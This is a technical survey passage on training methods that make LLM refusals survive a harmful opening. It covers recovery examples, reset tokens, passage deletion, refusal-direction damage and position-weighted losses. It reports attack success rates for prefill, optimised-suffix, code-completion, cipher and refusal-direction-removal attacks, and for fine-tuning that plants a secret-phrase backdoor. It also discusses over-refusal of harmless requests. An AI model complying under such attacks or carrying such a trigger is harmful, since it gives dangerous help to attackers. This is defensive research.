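Each example combines a harmful request $x$, a harmful response $h$ and a refusal $r$. The researchers cut the harmful response off after $k$ tokens and attach the refusal, often in the middle of a sentence. They then minimise:

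$$\alpha\,\mathbb{E}\big[-\log\pi_\theta(r\mid x,\,h_{\le k})\big]+(1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}\big[-\log\pi_\theta(y'\mid x')\big]$$

The first term makes the refusal more likely after the harmful opening. It omits the loss on the harmful tokens, so the model doesn't learn to write them. The second term is ordinary supervised fine-tuning on harmless instructions $x'$ and answers $y'$. The constant $\alpha$ was 0.2.

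Half the time $k$ is zero, which gives an ordinary refusal example. Otherwise $k$ is a whole number from 1 to 100, each equally likely.

The model was Llama-2-7B-Chat, which had already been through safety training. It wrote the refusals to 256 harmful requests, and a copy without safeguards wrote the harmful answers. The original model also answered the harmless instructions, so that training on them would preserve its usual behaviour. Over ten passes through the data, the model saw about 1,280 harmful openings, or roughly 13 of each length. With so few examples per length, what it learned at one length must largely have carried over to others.

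| Attack | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|
| 5-token prefill | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| 10-token prefill | 51.5% | 2.9% |
| 20-token prefill | 56.1% | 3.4% |
| 40-token prefill | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Optimised suffix, HEx-PHI | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Optimised suffix, AdvBench | 65.6% | 19.0% |
| Varied sampling settings, HEx-PHI | 54.9% | 11.3% |

The KL divergence from the base model also rose at later positions in harmful answers, so here greater divergence did come with better recovery. General quality fell slightly. On AlpacaEval, which doesn't measure over-refusal, the model's win rate against an older OpenAI model dropped from 51.8% to 49.5%. All four prefill lengths were within the range used in training, so these results don't cover longer prefills.

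Recovery training only partly protected against harmful fine-tuning. After fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples, the recovery-trained model complied with 55.2% of harmful requests and the original model with 88.9%. It protected much better against accidental damage. Fine-tuning on harmless dialogue summaries raised the original model's rate to 23.4%, but the recovery-trained model's only to 2.1%. Recovery training can therefore help a developer who adapts a model for ordinary work, but it won't stop someone determined to remove the safeguards.

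### Do the harmful openings matter?

Qi and colleagues compared the model before and after training, which can't separate the effect of harmful openings from that of extra refusal practice. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Surface Alignment*, provide the missing comparison. They trained four models on plain refusals, and again on the same data with harmful openings added. The table shows attack success rates:

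| Model | Prefill, original model | Prefill, plain refusals | Prefill, harmful openings | Suffix, plain refusals | Suffix, harmful openings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 86.8% | 82.7% | 3.0% | 62% | 50% |
| Llama-2-7B | 30.1% | 64.5% | 0.2% | 42% | 20% |
| Mistral-7B | 95.8% | 91.0% | 0.6% | 78% | 40% |
| Gemma-7B | 17.5% | 10.0% | 0.2% | 40% | 2% |

Training on plain refusals gave little protection against prefills and made Llama-2 twice as vulnerable. This is strong evidence that the harmful openings in the training data produce the recovery. It also fits Akhondzadeh and colleagues' proof that a loss on refusals alone doesn't require a model to recover.

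The benefit was less reliable for other attacks. When the harmful request was hidden in a code-completion task, adding harmful openings lowered attack success from 58.8% to 46.7% in Llama-3 but raised it from 77.5% to 92.5% in Mistral.

Harmful openings didn't consistently increase over-refusal either. On 200 harmless prompts, the refusal rate fell from 39.5% to 20.0% in Llama-3 and from 51.0% to 43.0% in Llama-2, but rose from 33.0% to 36.0% in Mistral and from 20.0% to 28.5% in Gemma. The training data for all these models included 500 prompts chosen to reduce over-refusal.

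### Learning to refuse at every position

A safety recovery example shows the model only one switch from harmful text to a refusal. Yuan, Jiao and colleagues (2024), in *Refuse Whenever You Feel Unsafe*, train the switch at every position in the harmful response. Their method, Decoupled Refusal Training (DeRTa), has this loss for each example:

$$L=-\log\pi_\theta(r\mid x,\,h_{<k})-\sum_{t=1}^{|h|}\log\pi_\theta(\text{sorry}\mid x,\,h_{<t})$$

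The first term resembles a safety recovery example, except that the cut can fall anywhere in the harmful response. The second trains the model to write "sorry" next at every position in that response, so a 200-token response gives the model 200 places to learn to stop.

Even a small chance of stopping at each token makes a long harmful response unlikely. If a model has a 5% chance of switching to a refusal at every token of harmful text, only 21% of harmful responses will get past 30 tokens ($0.95^{30}$).

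Yuan and colleagues trained on 3,000 harmful requests and 60,000 helpful examples, and had people judge the responses. The table shows attack success rates for Llama-3-70B, starting from the base model:

| Training | Code completion | Chat markers removed | Repeated rewriting | Cipher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary safety examples | 86.0% | 95.0% | 76.0% | 51.5% |
| Harmful openings only | 88.0% | 25.0% | 78.0% | 21.5% |
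| "Sorry" at every position only | 28.0% | 5.0% | 36.0% | 0.0% |
| Both | 21.5% | 4.0% | 24.0% | 0.0% |

The code-completion attack shows why later refusals can be useful. The harmful request becomes apparent only as the model fills in the code, so the model may have too little information at the first token to justify refusing. Harmful openings alone didn't help against this attack. DPO using the same safe and harmful answers didn't help either, so having harmful text somewhere in the training data isn't enough.

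The model did learn to refuse later in a response. With the "sorry" training, 22.3% of responses contained a refusal word after the 30th token. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Meta's aligned version of the smaller model, refused under attack in 480 cases, and in 478 of them the refusal word came within the first five tokens.

The drawback was severe over-refusal. The trained model refused 64.0% of harmless prompts that sound dangerous, such as a question about how to "kill" a Python program, compared with 18.8% after ordinary safety training. Adding 200 such prompts to the training data lowered the rate to 18.0%, but average attack success rose from 8.8% to 13.2%. The added prompts came from the same collection as the test prompts, so the improvement may be smaller on other harmless requests.

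A model that can stop at any point in a response has more chances to stop a harmless one by mistake. If it wrongly switches to a refusal at one token in 10,000, it will break off about 5% of harmless responses that are 500 tokens long. A method that works at every position therefore needs a very low error rate per token.

### Deleting the response and starting again

When a model refuses partway through a harmful response, the harmful text it has already written stays in place. *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety* (Zhang, Chi and colleagues, 2024) adds a special reset token to the model's vocabulary. When the model writes this token, the software that delivers the response discards the part of the response before it, and the model starts again. The discarded text stays in the model's context, where it may help the model produce a safer response.

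In supervised fine-tuning, the model sees the beginning of an unsafe response and learns to write the reset token followed by a safe response. DPO then uses two kinds of pairs. The first teaches the model to prefer an unsafe beginning followed by a reset and a safe response over the complete unsafe response. The second discourages needless resets by teaching it to prefer a safe response over one that begins the same way but then resets and becomes unsafe.

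The two responses in a pair begin with the same tokens, which cancel exactly in the DPO loss. The training signal therefore starts at the token where one response resets and the other continues.

Supervised fine-tuning alone had little effect. Llama-3-8B used the reset token on only 0.2% of the harmful test prompts, and its rate of unsafe responses was 4.8%, compared with 5.3% without reset training. After DPO, it reset on 49.9% of the prompts, and its unsafe rate was 1.5%, compared with 5.2% for DPO without resets. Recovery in the OLMo checkpoints also improved most at the DPO stage.

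Prefill attacks succeeded 2.6% of the time against the Llama model with resets, compared with 85.0% without them. For the smaller Gemma-2-2B, the rates were 11.6% with resets and 50.4% without. Zhang and colleagues also tried a suffix optimised both to elicit harm and to suppress the reset token. It succeeded against the Llama model with resets 21.0% of the time, not much more than the 16.5% for an ordinary optimised suffix.

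A model can still respond unsafely after a reset, because the harmful prompt is still in its context. One attack, which evolves long jailbreak prompts, succeeded 37.0% of the time against Llama even though the model reset in 84.5% of cases. Only 15.5% of responses had no reset, so at least 21.5% of all responses must have been unsafe after one.

Many of the resets were unnecessary. The model reset on about half the harmful prompts, although only about one response in twenty was unsafe without resets. On these prompts, resets delayed the first text that the user keeps by an average of one second and cut the rate of useful output by about 12%. Making the reset token slightly less likely removed most of this slowdown with little loss of safety. The model almost never reset on tests unrelated to safety.

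The method assumes that users cannot type or suppress the reset token. A company that controls its own software can ensure this, but people who run the model themselves can suppress the token.

### Repairing one passage

Discarding a whole response is wasteful if only a small part of it is harmful. *BSAFE* (Sel, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that writes pages of accurate code with a single offensive comment. Its method trains the model to mark the harmful passage, repeat it, write a replacement and continue.

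The paper reports a test of the training on 100 responses that began well and then turned harmful. Attack success against Gemma-2-9B was 52% before the training and 9% after it. Attack success was 45% with a comparison method that the paper calls resetting and attributes to Qi and colleagues. The scoring may have put this method at a disadvantage, because their training leaves the harmful text in place and the judge counted a response as harmful if it contained any harmful information, even if the model then refused.

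Google researchers Sel, Keshava and colleagues (2026) developed the idea further in *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback*. Their model writes one token for the type of violation and another for the number of tokens to delete. The delivery software removes that many tokens and shows the user what follows. It holds back a small buffer of text so that it can do this while the response is still being written.

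The model first learns from 300,000 examples made by inserting harmful passages into good answers. The original answer shows exactly what to delete and how to continue. Reinforcement learning then uses the model's own responses, with another language model as a critic. The reward depends on what the model did:

| Response | Reward |
|---|---|
| Safe throughout, no deletion | 1 |
| Harmful, no deletion | −1 |
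| Harmful passage deleted, result safe and useful | 1 |
| Harmful passage deleted, result unsafe, incoherent or useless | −0.2 |
| Harmless passage deleted | −0.5 |

Suppose the latest passage is harmful with probability $q$, the rest of the response is safe, and corrections always succeed. Continuing then has an expected reward of $1-2q$, while deleting has an expected reward of $1.5q-0.5$. Deleting is better when $q$ is above 3/7, or about 43%.

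Under these rewards, a response that turns harmful and then recovers scores at least as high as one that is safe throughout. Training therefore discourages the model from starting harmful passages mainly because some attempts to recover fail.

The results fit this analysis. On harmful requests from the LMSYS dataset, attack success was 24% for the original model, 14% after the supervised stage and 1% after reinforcement learning. Most of this improvement disappeared when the researchers blocked the deletion tokens in the final model, which raised attack success from 1% to 18%. Blocking them only in the middle of responses raised it to 7%. Reinforcement learning may also make the model less likely to begin harmful text, as Sel, Keshava and colleagues suggest.

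Training the model on its own mistakes seems to have helped it recognise ordinary harmful responses. Against an attack that inserts harmful text midway through a response, which closely resembles the supervised examples, the supervised stage alone did about as well as the full method, with attack success rates between 3% and 7% for both. Scores on four general knowledge and reasoning tests barely changed, but those tests don't measure over-refusal.

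### Disabling the refusal signal

An attack can also prevent a model from recovering by weakening the internal signal that normally leads to a refusal. DeepRefusal, the method in *Beyond Surface Alignment*, combines harmful openings of 20 to 25 tokens with random damage to this signal.

The researchers first find a refusal direction by comparing average activations, much as in the steering experiments described earlier, and keep the candidate that best turns refusals on and off. If $a_{l,t}$ is the activation at layer $l$ and token $t$, and $\hat r$ is the refusal direction scaled to length one, the altered activation is:

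$$a'_{l,t}=a_{l,t}-Q_l\,M_{l,t}\,\hat r\,(\hat r^{\top}a_{l,t})$$

The last part removes the activation's component along the refusal direction. This happens only when the switches $Q_l$ and $M_{l,t}$ are both 1. Each is 1 with probability $p$ and otherwise 0, so at $p=0.5$ the removal happens a quarter of the time. The model still has to produce the refusal, so it must rebuild the signal in the layers and tokens left intact or produce the refusal another way.

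Xie and colleagues varied $p$ in Llama-3-8B. One of their attacks removes the refusal direction from the activations while the model responds:

| $p$ | Success of signal removal | Success of prefill | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (harmful openings only) | 77.7% | 3.0% | 20.0% |
| 0.1 | 79.7% | 0.0% | 22.0% |
| 0.3 | 73.5% | 0.0% | 23.5% |
| 0.5 | 3.3% | 0.0% | 28.5% |
| 0.7 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 40.5% |
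| 1 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 49.5% |

The direction was recalculated for each trained model, so the attack didn't fail merely because the signal's direction had changed.

Training on harmful openings alone protects against prefills but not against signal removal. When the researchers instead damaged the signal during training and left out the harmful openings, signal removal never succeeded, but prefills succeeded 83.7% of the time. A model can therefore learn to refuse without its usual signal and still fail to recover from harmful text in its own response.

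Damaging the signal also helped against some attacks not used in training. At $p=0.5$, the code-completion attack no longer worked on Llama-3, but it still succeeded 73.5% of the time on Mistral. But over-refusal rose, and Llama-3's score on a conversation test fell from 6.89 to 5.94 out of 10. Plain refusal training on the same data lowered that score to 6.27, so signal damage caused only part of the drop.

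### Redirecting the reasoning

A reasoning model's harmful start may come in its thinking trace, and the model can recover by correcting its reasoning before it answers. *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking* (2025) describes RECAP, a reinforcement learning method that prefills some thinking traces with reasoning that is unsafe for harmful requests or too cautious for harmless ones. To get a high reward, the model has to overturn this reasoning and produce a good final response.

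Recovery here also includes dropping an unfounded worry and answering a harmless request. None of the other methods in this section trains the model to recover from a needless refusal it has already begun.

*Self-ReSET* (2026) compares RECAP with its own method, which teaches models to recover from unsafe reasoning they produced themselves. After 50 tokens of such reasoning, R1-Distill-Llama-8B had a safety score of 17.9 out of 100 without either method, 72.4 with RECAP and 82.1 with Self-ReSET. For R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, the scores were 13.7, 38.9 and 74.8. Recovery was harder after longer stretches of unsafe reasoning.

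### What the user is left with

A low attack success rate can describe quite different responses:

| Method | What the model does after a harmful start | What happens to the harmful text |
|---|---|---|
| Safety recovery examples, DeRTa, DeepRefusal | Refuses, often abruptly | Stays in the response |
| Reset token | Starts a new response | Deleted along with everything before the reset |
| BSAFE, backtracking feedback | Replaces or deletes a passage and continues | Only the harmful passage is removed |
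| RECAP | Corrects its reasoning, then answers or refuses | Stays in the thinking trace |

Leaving the harmful opening in place does little damage in a prefill attack, because the attacker already has that text, but it matters more when the model wrote the opening itself. To check for this problem, Yuan and colleagues rescored DeRTa's responses, counting any harmful step or piece of information as a failure even if a refusal followed. The results hardly changed, so the model almost always refused before providing anything harmful.

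Deletion works only if the user hasn't yet seen the text. With a 50-token buffer, the software can't take back the first 30 tokens of an 80-token harmful passage. A longer buffer could hold the whole passage, but would make every user wait longer.

Some training stops the harm without producing a usable response. Circuit breakers, for example, disrupt the activations that lead to harmful output. This cut prefill success on Llama-3-8B to 0.6%, but both Xie and colleagues and Sel, Keshava and colleagues report that the model then writes gibberish. An attack success rate counts this as a success for the defence, even though a user who made an innocent request would get neither an answer nor an explanation. (Xie and colleagues also report a large loss of mathematical ability in this model. However, its mathematics and general knowledge scores are identical to those listed for Mistral, which suggests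 a copying error.)

There is also an objection to refusing midway at all. If $y_{\le t}$ is the response so far and $r$ is a refusal, stopping reduces harm only when:

$$\text{Harm}(y_{\le t},\,r)<\mathbb{E}\big[\text{Harm}(y)\mid x,\,y_{\le t}\big]$$

The left side is the harm from stopping partway and refusing, and the right side is the expected harm if the model continues. Safety recovery examples and DeRTa always treat stopping as the right choice. That is reasonable for instructions on building a weapon, where each further step adds to the harm.

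But suppose a teacher asks for an analysis of an extremist pamphlet, and the response sets out the pamphlet's claims before rebutting them. If the model refuses after stating the claims, the teacher gets propaganda without a rebuttal. Likewise, an answer about a medicine might state the dangerous dose but stop before explaining how to get help after an overdose. Resetting would avoid leaving a misleading fragment, but it would also discard a legitimate answer.

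A model with good judgment would recognise that these responses are acceptable as a whole. Backtracking feedback partly teaches this, because it penalises deleting harmless text and rewards a correction only if the result is useful. The over-refusal tests of DeRTa and DeepRefusal don't measure this judgment, since they start from an empty response. A better test would start the model partway through answers like the teacher's and compare whether stopping or finishing does more harm.

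## What do objectives that weight positions unevenly do?

Unlike recovery training, which changes the text a model learns from, position-weighted objectives can keep the same text and change how much each token counts or how far its probability may move. Some protect the opening of a response during later fine-tuning, some give the opening extra weight in preference training, and some try to train the positions after it.

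### Protecting the opening

Qi and colleagues designed a loss for companies that let customers fine-tune an aligned model on their own data. If such fine-tuning removes refusals mainly by changing the first few tokens, then limiting the change there should preserve them. For a training response $y$, the loss is:

$$L=-\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{2}{\beta_t}\log\sigma\Big(\beta_t\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{aligned}}(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t})}\Big)$$

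Here $\pi_{\text{aligned}}$ is the model before fine-tuning, and $\beta_t$ sets how tightly the loss restricts change at position $t$. Qi and colleagues set $\beta_t$ to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for tokens 2 to 5, and 0.1 for the rest.

The gradient is the same as in ordinary supervised fine-tuning, except that each token's term has a weight:

$$w_t=2\,\sigma(\beta_t\Delta_t),\qquad \Delta_t=\log\pi_{\text{aligned}}(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t})-\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t})$$

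Before the first update the two models are identical, so $\Delta_t$ is 0 and every weight is 1. As training makes a token more likely, its weight falls:

| Gain in the token's log-probability | $\beta=0.1$ | $\beta=0.5$ | $\beta=2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 nats | 0.90 | 0.54 | 0.04 |
| 9 nats | 0.58 | 0.02 | 0.00000003 |

Suppose the aligned model gives a compliant token a probability of 0.01%. A gain of 2 nats raises that to 0.07%, while a gain of 9 nats raises it to 81%. With $\beta=2$, training has almost stopped pushing the probability up by the time it reaches 0.07%, whereas with $\beta=0.1$ training is still pushing at more than half strength at 81%.

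The weight is never negative, so this loss can stop making a token more likely but can't make it less likely again. This matters at the start of training, when all the weights are 1 and a few large updates could remove the refusals before the weights fall enough to limit the change. Qi and colleagues therefore raised the learning rate gradually over the first ten updates. After training on harmful examples, the attack success rate on Llama-2-7B-Chat was 4.6% with this warm-up and 29.1% without it.

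The table compares the constrained loss with the standard one. From the "obedience" data, the model learns to describe itself as absolutely obedient. From the "trigger" data, it learns to answer harmful requests only when they contain a secret phrase.

| Training data and measure | Llama-2, standard | Llama-2, constrained | Gemma, standard | Gemma, constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful examples, attack success | 88.9% | 4.6% | 81.6% | 1.9% |
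| Obedience, attack success | 79.5% | 8.1% | 83.6% | 9.1% |
| Trigger, attack success with the phrase | 90.9% | 10.9% | 82.3% | 1.9% |
| Dialogue summaries, attack success | 23.4% | 3.2% | 2.0% | 2.4% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K), accuracy | 41.7% | 37.4% | 63.3% | 63.6% |

Llama-2 solved 25.5% of the GSM8K problems before fine-tuning, so the constraint reduced its improvement from fine-tuning by about a quarter. The constraint did not reduce Gemma's improvement.

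### What the position weights contribute

Qi and colleagues also trained Llama-2 with the same $\beta$ at every position:

| $\beta$ | Harmful examples | Obedience | Trigger | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, then 2, then 0.1 | 4.6% | 8.1% | 10.9% | 37.4% |
| 0.1 everywhere | 86.2% | 41.6% | 74.4% | 39.4% |
| 0.5 everywhere | 7.2% | 17.1% | 24.3% | 34.8% |
| 2 everywhere | 0.5% | 3.4% | 1.4% | 2.1% |

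The first two rows differ only in the weights on the first five tokens, yet attack success after training on harmful examples differs by more than 80 percentage points. This is the best evidence that fine-tuning removes this model's refusals by changing the opening tokens. The practical advantage of uneven weights is smaller, because a uniform weight of 0.5 protects almost as well against harmful examples and scores less than three points lower on GSM8K. The gap in protection is wider for the other two attacks.

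When the constraint is set to 2 at every position, GSM8K accuracy drops far below the 25.5% the model had before fine-tuning. So applying a tight constraint everywhere damages the model rather than just keeping it from changing.

When the customer's data is harmless, the warm-up seems to provide nearly all the protection. On ordinary requests, Llama-2 is very likely to open with phrases such as "Sure, I'd be happy to help!", while many training datasets go straight to the answer. The first tokens therefore produce very large gradients, which Qi and colleagues suspect disrupt the refusal openings as a side effect. Attack success reached 22.1% after ten updates on dialogue summaries and was 25.5% after more than 600.

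A warm-up prevents most of this. After training on the summaries with the standard loss and a warm-up, attack success was 3.8%, compared with 3.2% for the constrained loss. GSM8K accuracy was 41.6%, about the same as without a warm-up. A company that trusts its customers' data could therefore get most of the constraint's benefit without giving up accuracy. On harmful examples, the warm-up alone did not help (attack success was 89.4%), so the constraint is needed there.

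The constrained loss preserves the alignment a model already has but doesn't deepen it. A model that complies after a harmful prefill will probably still do so after constrained fine-tuning. The method also depends on the company being the one that runs the training, because someone with a copy of the model can use the standard loss instead.

### When the opening survives and the refusal doesn't

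Harmful fine-tuning can also damage the later part of a refusal. In *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing*, Tian, Li and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on harmful coding examples and gave it 110 harmful requests. The model assigned a probability of at least 0.3 to a refusal opening for every request, yet in 83 cases it began to refuse and then wrote harmful content. This happened even for 22 of the 32 requests where the refusal opening had a probability of at least 0.9. Ordinary aligned models almost never do this when not under attack, so the fine-tuning must have weakened the model's usual tendency to finish a refusal it has begun.

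Their defence, SAFEHOLD, adds two terms to the customer's loss. The company chooses eight harmful requests $x_1,\dots,x_8$ and writes one refusal $r$ of $K$ tokens. Every update then minimises:

$$L_{\text{customer}}+\frac{0.6}{8}\sum_{i=1}^{8}D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x_i)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{aligned}}(\cdot\mid x_i)\big)-\frac{1}{8K}\sum_{i=1}^{8}\sum_{c=1}^{K}\log\pi_\theta(r_c\mid x_i,\,r_{<c})$$

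The objective is position-weighted because its KL term applies only to the first response token. Unlike the loss of Qi and colleagues, this term pulls the first token's probabilities back if they have moved. The last term trains every token of the refusal equally.

Tian and colleagues tested five models on three sets of harmful coding requests after 600 updates on 300 harmful examples. The table gives the average attack success rate:

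| Terms added to the customer's loss | Attack success |
|---|---|
| None | 95.1% |
| KL at the first token | 71.9% |
| KL at the first token, plus the refusal's first token | 61.7% |
| Whole refusal, no KL | 43.3% |
| KL at the first token, plus the whole refusal | 23.1% |

Here, protecting only the first token leaves most of the damage in place, which seems to conflict with the results for the constrained loss. At least two differences could explain this. The constrained loss covers five tokens instead of one, and it limits change on every example in the customer's data, whereas SAFEHOLD's KL term has to generalise from eight requests.

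Single results from these experiments are also noisy, and all the versions in the table used one random seed. When Tian and colleagues strengthened the KL term on its own in Llama-3.1-8B, attack success fell from 76.7% to 47.2%, then rose to 92.4%. The overall ranking is more reliable because the full method did best in all 15 combinations of model and test set.

SAFEHOLD also does more than preserve alignment, because the refusal examples taught the models to refuse requests they used to accept. Compliance with these requests fell from 52.0% in the original models to a final rate of 23.1%. Over-refusal was only 2.7%, but without a defence, the fine-tuned models refused 59% of harmless requests while complying with 95% of harmful ones. It's hard to see why training on compliance would do that, and I would not put much weight on the over-refusal comparison until someone explains it.

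All of SAFEHOLD's refusals start from an empty response. Its loss therefore applies to late positions in a refusal but never trains the model on what to do after a harmful opening.

### Giving early tokens more weight

Preference training can also deliberately favour the opening of a response. In *Earlier Tokens Contribute More*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) observed that DPO changed three aligned models most at the early tokens, and that the models already predicted late tokens with probabilities of up to about 0.9. They inferred that late tokens have little room to improve, so training should concentrate on early ones.

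That inference is weak. A highly predictable token can still belong to a bad answer, if the answer went wrong earlier or if the model assigns high probability to a mistake. DPO changes the opening most, but this doesn't show that it should change the opening even more.

The method multiplies each token's log ratio $\ell_t$ in the DPO loss by a factor that shrinks with position:

$$L=-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\rho_\gamma(y_w)-\rho_\gamma(y_l)]\big),\qquad \rho_\gamma(y)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\gamma^{\,t-1}\,\ell_t$$

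Setting $\gamma=1$ gives ordinary DPO. The best value in the experiments was 0.98, which halves the weight about every 34 tokens. In a 500-token response, the first 100 tokens then have 87% of the total weight, compared with 20% in ordinary DPO.

Shao and colleagues support a $\gamma$ below 1 with a bound on how far the trained model can fall short of an ideal one. For a response of $H$ tokens, with each token's reward between $-R$ and $R$, the bound is:

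$$2R\,\big(H-S+S^2\tau\big),\qquad S=\frac{1-\gamma^H}{1-\gamma}$$

$S$ is the total weight on the response, and $\tau$ is the average distance between the two models' next-token probabilities. When $S$ is small, much of the late reward is ignored, and when $S$ is large, errors add up. If $\tau$ is fixed, the upper bound is lowest at $S=1/(2\tau)$. A $\gamma$ of 0.98 gives an $S$ of about 50, which would minimize the bound if $\tau$ were 0.01. However, $\tau$ depends on the training, and therefore on $\gamma$, and the value that minimizes the bound may not work best.

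The benchmark gains are substantial. The table shows win rates after training on pairs of the model's own responses, ranked by a reward model. The AlpacaEval 2 win rates are adjusted for length.

| Model | AlpacaEval 2, DPO | AlpacaEval 2, with decay | Arena-Hard, DPO | Arena-Hard, with decay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 47.6% | 53.5% | 42.4% | 47.3% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 53.4% | 59.7% | 56.7% | 66.4% |
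| Mistral-NeMo-12B | 53.3% | 62.1% | 59.0% | 62.3% |

Scores barely moved on a third benchmark, MT-Bench. Human evaluators' preferences were consistent with the larger gains. They compared 200 pairs of Gemma answers to AlpacaEval questions and preferred the decay-trained model's answer 116 times and the DPO model's 48 times.

### Why the decay helps

The early tokens may not fully explain these gains. DPO tends to make models long-winded, because preferred responses are often longer and every extra token can add to $\rho$. Lengthening a response from 200 to 400 tokens doubles the total weight in ordinary DPO but adds only about 2% when $\gamma$ is 0.98. The decay therefore removes much of the advantage of longer responses, and the trained models did write shorter answers. Values of $\gamma$ slightly above 1 did worse than ordinary DPO. Shao and colleagues take this as a sign that early tokens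 are crucial, but a $\gamma$ above 1 also makes the length problem worse.

Favouring the opening isn't enough to produce the full gain, because the shape of the decay also matters. Shao and colleagues tried two versions on Gemma that gave no weight to tokens beyond a cut-off. One gave full weight to every token before the cut-off, and the other reduced the weight linearly. Both beat DPO by less than three points on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard. A power-law decline, which is steep at first and then slow, beat exponential decay on Arena-Hard (71.2% against 66.4%) but not on AlpacaEval 2 (57.7% against 59.7%).

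None of these benchmarks tests refusals or compares the beginning of an answer with its end. GSM8K comes closest to testing quality late in a response, because the answer comes after the working. Llama-3-8B scored 78.5% before preference training, 70.5% after DPO and 72.0% after DPO with decay. Gemma scored 87.4%, 88.5% and 88.9% in the same three conditions. So adding decay did not reduce accuracy compared with DPO, at least on problems whose solutions are usually short.

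The decay is a bigger concern for longer responses. Suppose two responses are identical until token 300, where one gives dangerous details and the other stays general. The weight at that point is about 0.002, so the model learns almost nothing about that choice from the pair. The reset-token method described earlier relies on pairs that share a beginning, and a decay this steep would leave many of them with little effect on training.

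### Rewarding recovery at every position

Young's recovery penalty is meant to train the positions that standard objectives neglect. It starts from a set $\mathcal{R}$ of recovery tokens, such as "Sorry", and a collection $Q$ of harmful text. The objective adds a penalty for failing to write a recovery token at each position in that text:

$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}[\text{Harm}(y)]+\mu\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim Q}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\gamma^{\,t-1}\big(1-\pi_\theta(\mathcal{R}\mid x,\,y_{<t})\big)\Big]+D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{base}})$$

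Because the harmful text comes from $Q$ and not from the model, the penalty still applies when the model would hardly ever write such text itself. Ordinary reinforcement learning fails to train recovery because the model so rarely writes harmful text, and using $Q$ addresses this directly.

Beyond the harm horizon, Young solves for the best probabilities exactly. Let $p_0$ be the base model's probability of writing a recovery token at some position, and $p$ the trained model's. With $b=\mu\gamma^{t-1}$, the quantity to minimise there is:

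$$b\,(1-p)+p\log\frac{p}{p_0}+(1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{1-p_0}$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}=\log\frac{p_0}{1-p_0}+\mu\gamma^{\,t-1}$$

The penalty simply adds $\mu\gamma^{t-1}$ to the log-odds of recovery. Take a base probability of 0.001 at every position and $\mu=7$:

| Token position | Added log-odds, $\gamma=0.99$ | Recovery, $\gamma=0.99$ | Recovery, $\gamma=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
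| 1 | 7.0 | 52% | 52% |
| 10 | 6.4 | 37% | 52% |
| 100 | 2.6 | 1.3% | 52% |
| 500 | 0.05 | 0.1% | 52% |

With $\gamma=0.99$, the model behaves like the base model again by token 500. With $\mu=7$, the chance of recovery at each token falls below 5% after about 57 tokens of harmful text, and doubling $\mu$ to 14 delays this by only 69 tokens.

These probabilities are per token, however, so even a figure of 1.3% at a single position can add up to a substantial chance of producing a recovery token over a longer continuation. If the model continues from token 100 to token 199, the probability of at least one recovery token is about 44%, compared with about 10% for the base model.

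With $\gamma=1$, recovery is equally likely at every position, but divergence from the base model keeps growing. In this example, each position adds 2.9 nats, or about 1,460 nats over 500 tokens of harmful text. With $\gamma=0.99$, the total levels off at about 60 nats. Because of this divergence, Young expects deep alignment to reduce fluency or knowledge somewhat.

The KL divergence may be much lower in ordinary use. The objective averages it over text that the model writes itself, in which harmful openings are rare, while the exact solution treats harmful text as equally common in both averages. A model that seldom reaches such text can change its behaviour there with little effect on the overall divergence.

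### Problems with the recovery penalty

By the theory's own measure, a recovery beyond the harm horizon can't reduce harm. The penalty is therefore useful only before the horizon, or where the harm score misses something, such as the difference between one page of dangerous instructions and five.

Training might also take a long time to reach the optimum, because the gradient of this penalty is small when recovery is unlikely. With respect to the log-odds of recovery, the gradient is proportional to $p(1-p)$, which is about 0.001 when $p$ is 0.001. The "sorry" loss in Decoupled Refusal Training, which Yuan and colleagues tested on real models, uses $-\log p$ instead. Its gradient is proportional to $1-p$, which is about a thousand times larger at $p=0.001$. This loss also weights all positions equally, so it is close to a practical version of Young's penalty with $\gamma=1$.

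Lastly, the penalty measures recovery tokens, not whether the response ends up safe. Young's examples of these tokens include "I", which can begin a refusal or the next harmful sentence. The fine-tuned coding model that apologised and then complied would have scored well on this penalty. Young reports no experiments, so nobody knows how often this would happen.

### Pushing further from the base model

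Bach and colleagues choose what to train by comparing the base model with the aligned model, rather than by position. At each position in a harmful answer, they look for tokens to which the base model gives a higher probability than the aligned model does. They call these tokens base-favoured and interpret them as places where safety training is incomplete.

Their method takes the 100 tokens with the largest difference at each position and penalises the square of their logits. The model also learns to imitate a teacher that exaggerates the effect of alignment:

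$$\text{logits}_{\text{teacher}}=1.2\times\text{logits}_{\text{aligned}}-0.2\times\text{logits}_{\text{base}}$$

It trains on 330 harmful requests with harmful answers and on 5,000 mathematics problems.

Although the paper describes late positions as undertrained, its loss has no explicit position weight. The penalty is stronger where there are more base-favoured tokens, but if the count covers only the 100 selected tokens, out of about 128,000 in Llama 3's vocabulary, this changes the penalty by less than 0.2%. In harmful contexts, base-favoured tokens are also more common early (about 45 at the first three positions) than late (about 35 from the fifteenth position on).

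A deeper problem with reading base-favoured tokens as a sign of unfinished work is that they are, by definition, tokens that alignment has already made less likely. Since probabilities add up to one, any change to them produces some base-favoured tokens, and a token that alignment had suppressed completely would be the most base-favoured of all. Bach and colleagues found that such tokens became more frequent after their training, which makes sense if the training suppresses them but not if they are a sign of unfinished work. A simpler description is that the method extends the change alignment made at each position.

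Whatever the explanation, it makes prefills much less effective:

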